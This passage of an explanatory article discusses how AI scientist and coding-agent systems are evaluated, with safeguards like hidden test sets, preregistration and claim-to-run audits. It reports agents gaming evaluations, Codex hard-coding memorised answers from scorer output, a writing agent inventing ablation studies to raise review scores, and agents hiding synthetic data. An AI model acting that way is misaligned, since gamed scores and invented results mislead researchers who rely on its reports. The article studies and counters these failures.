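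*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) tested what agents do when they can see the evaluation data but can't edit the scorer. The agents had to write a program that identifies Quran verses in 258 error-prone speech transcripts and splits each transcript by verse, or rejects it if it isn't a recitation. The score adds three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of at most an hour or 30 experiments.

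Codex's average score was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. But Codex's programs each contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely memorised answers to individual transcripts, while Claude Code's contained none. The instructions didn't forbid memorising, and the scorer's error reports printed the correct answers.

For a second study, the researchers set aside 107 transcripts as a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared. On the hidden transcripts, Codex still did better at identifying and splitting verses (0.085 against 0.121), but its tenfold lead was gone. Because the researchers made all four changes at once and ran each agent three times, the study can't show which change mattered most. Hiding the test set also meant that the agents could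 no longer use about 40% of the data for development.

### Hiding test scores from the judge

The obvious fix for the judge in Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 is to leave test scores out of its input. Reversing the scores, as Luo and colleagues did, could then no longer affect its choice. Nobody seems to have tested this fix in these two systems, but this part of its effect follows from the design.

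The judge would still choose by validation scores, and the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. This does little harm if the final score comes from data that played no part in the choice. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes a search for ways to make agents use fewer tokens, enforces this separation strictly. The researchers freeze a candidate before its final evaluation. If the candidate fails, they reject it and don't use the result to guide further search.

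In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) limited what agents could learn from validation scores. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, including census data, images and text. In one condition the agents saw each model's full validation score, and in the other they learned only whether the model beat the best one so far. The agents with less information did at least as well on held-out data for all eight datasets.

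It also limits how much an agent can fit its model to the validation data. Suppose an agent may submit 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. The final model can depend on the validation data only through which of these patterns occurred. With *N* possible patterns and *n* validation examples, the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy is at most

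√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. For 5,000 examples and an overall error probability of 5%, divided equally among the seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed on the five classification datasets were at most 1.9 points.

Full scores didn't cause noticeable overfitting either, as long as the prompt was neutral and the agents couldn't open the validation data. When the researchers gave them the data and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result in 38 of 102 checkpoints. This isn't a typical rate, because the researchers had deliberately made overfitting easy, in some cases with smaller validation sets or wrong labels. But like the Quran study, the result suggests that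 developers should hide the data as well as the scores.

Neither restriction affects which benchmark the system picks in the first place.

### Registering the test in advance

A registration for the spam filter might read: "Test on all 1,000 benchmark messages and on the evasive spam. Report F1 for spam. Success means beating the baseline by 0.03 on both sets." If the system later drops the evasive spam, it has to log the change, the reason and any test scores it had already seen.

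Preregistration would expose metric switching, moved success criteria and dropped datasets. It would not have prevented the bias towards easy benchmarks that Luo and colleagues measured, because The AI Scientist v2 chose its benchmarks in its idea file, before it had any results, and would have registered those same easy benchmarks.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes registering studies in which AI agents are the participants. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark on which agents plan a year of irreversible experiments, shows how software can enforce a registration. Its researchers computed a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each of 167 files. The run could not start unless every hash matched the registered one, and later versions of the registration recorded which files had changed. The check did not cover the registration documents, whose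 hashes the researchers recorded only afterwards. It also constrained the researchers rather than an AI scientist system.

The closest evidence on whether registration works comes from the simulated experiments in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, where committing to each analysis before seeing new data removed most of the excess false positives. But *COMPare* found that registration alone did not stop outcome switching in medicine, so someone also has to compare the paper with the plan. For an AI scientist system, a program could do part of this by checking the dataset, number of rows and metric in the results file against the plan.

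Developers also need a rule for when the registered test is impossible. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026 β Challenge Guide (for agents)* sensibly allows a toy setup or synthetic data only if the real setup is unavailable or infeasible, and requires agents to label the result as a toy and state the obstacle. Giving agents this honest way to finish is likely to help, since agents in SciIntegrity-Bench hid synthetic data less often without pressure to complete the task.

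### Inheriting the test from a published paper

Jr. AI Scientist, from the University of Tokyo, has a coding agent edit the code of a published paper. That code comes with the datasets, metric and baseline, so the system doesn't need to choose a benchmark or rebuild the baseline. Jr. AI Scientist's developers tried it on three papers, two about recognising images that belong to none of the known classes and one about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

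*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* compared the resulting papers with the code and results, and found no leakage of test data in the three that were released. But it also describes several failures that inherited benchmarks did not prevent.

In the image task, the evaluation code follows the convention of processing images in batches that contain either only known classes or only unknown ones. The coding agent often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch. Those statistics differ between the two kinds of batch, so they indirectly revealed whether an image's class was known. Performance seemed to improve, although the agent had not changed the data or the metric. An expert would spot the error immediately, but the developers expect it to persist even as coding agents improve.

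When an automated reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the system's writing agent often invented them, and the review score went up. The developers told the agent not to invent data and, particularly important, gave it well-organised summaries of the real results. At least two of the three released papers still described experiments that never took place.

Selection remained a problem. The developers tried about ten ideas for each baseline paper to find one that beat it, and a person then picked the best of six manuscripts. They concede that some improvements may be due to chance and might not carry over to other datasets.

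Inheriting a test limits the system to improving existing methods, and any weakness in the original benchmarks carries over. It also moves the choice to a person, who may also have reasons to pick an easy one. The developers chose their baseline papers partly because the experiments needed little computing time. They did not run a version that picked its own benchmarks, so their study can't show how much inheriting benchmarks improved the tests.

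### Linking every claim to a run

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCientist, a system that writes a "validation contract" before each experiment. The contract specifies the baseline, the permitted changes and the files the experiment must produce. A separate agent checks these before the project can continue, and failed checks stay in the record. If the evidence is incomplete, XCientist has to narrow its claim. For example, one project improved a memory system's F1 score from 0.306 to 0.391, but some tests of individual components were missing, so the result supports a claim only about the memory system as a whole.

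The researchers audited XCientist and three other systems on three research tasks. They checked whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. These are the totals over all tasks and kinds of check:

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatch | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
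| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |

XCientist's main advantage is that its claims are much easier to check, which is unsurprising because its developers built it to keep the records they looked for in their audit. It is less clear whether XCientist also makes fewer false claims. EvoScientist had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches, though there could be more among its many unverifiable claims.

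The link from a claim to its evidence also has to identify the exact run, dataset and metric. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files lets most misattributed numbers through. A claim can still link correctly to a run on an easy benchmark, so this design makes a poor choice of test easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

### When the test has to change

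The main objection to fixing the test in advance is that research sometimes needs a new one. If no benchmark for evasive spam exists, a system limited to established benchmarks would have to test its spam filter on something like the old chain letters. A fixed score also encourages narrow optimisation. Codex's memorised verse numbers are an extreme case, and the notes on autoresearch describe most of its improvements as adjustments to settings.

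A fixed metric can also be faulty. In the Quran study, the hidden test set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, so wrongly accepting one of them added 0.5 to the score. One such mistake by Codex outweighed every other difference between the agents.

The best reply is to allow changes but record and justify them. When part of their own metric was unreliable, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept reporting the registered score, added a second score without that part, and explained why. They also corrected a wrong label that both agents had noticed, and stated which version of the data each result used. In their audit, Wang and colleagues likewise don't count a documented design change as a mismatch if the method description and conclusions change with it.

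A written justification for changing the test is more useful if the paper also reports the method's result on the original test and the baseline's result on the new one. Readers can then see whether the change made the method look better. If the system had already seen the new test data, it also needs a fresh test set.

### Audits and rules for venues

Luo and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs and audit their own systems for these failures, and that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper by an AI scientist system. They acknowledge that storage and proprietary systems could make this difficult. The Jr. AI Scientist risk report is a good example of a developer's audit. Some of the system's papers got higher automated review scores than the one its developers selected but contained more invented numbers and claims, so review scores can't replace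 an audit.

No major journal or conference appears to have adopted the full rule by late 2026. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, required one checklist on methods and ethics and another on how much of the work AI had done (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Its website also has a column for the results of automated audits of submitted code. CAISc 2026, a similar conference in July 2026, asks for checklists on AI involvement, human intervention and reproducibility in its *Call For Papers*. For problems with verifiable solutions, the organisers build the automated checks themselves, so the submitting system doesn't choose its own test. Open-ended research has a separate track without such checks.

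The closest match to the recommendation is AutoResearch 2026's *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists*, a call for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It requires papers produced mainly by AI to include "a reproducible transcript (logs, code, prompts)". The organisers wrote the call before NeurIPS had accepted the workshop, so it doesn't show that the rule took effect. NeurIPS (2026), by contrast, required people to write substantially all of the text in its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view rather than report experiments.
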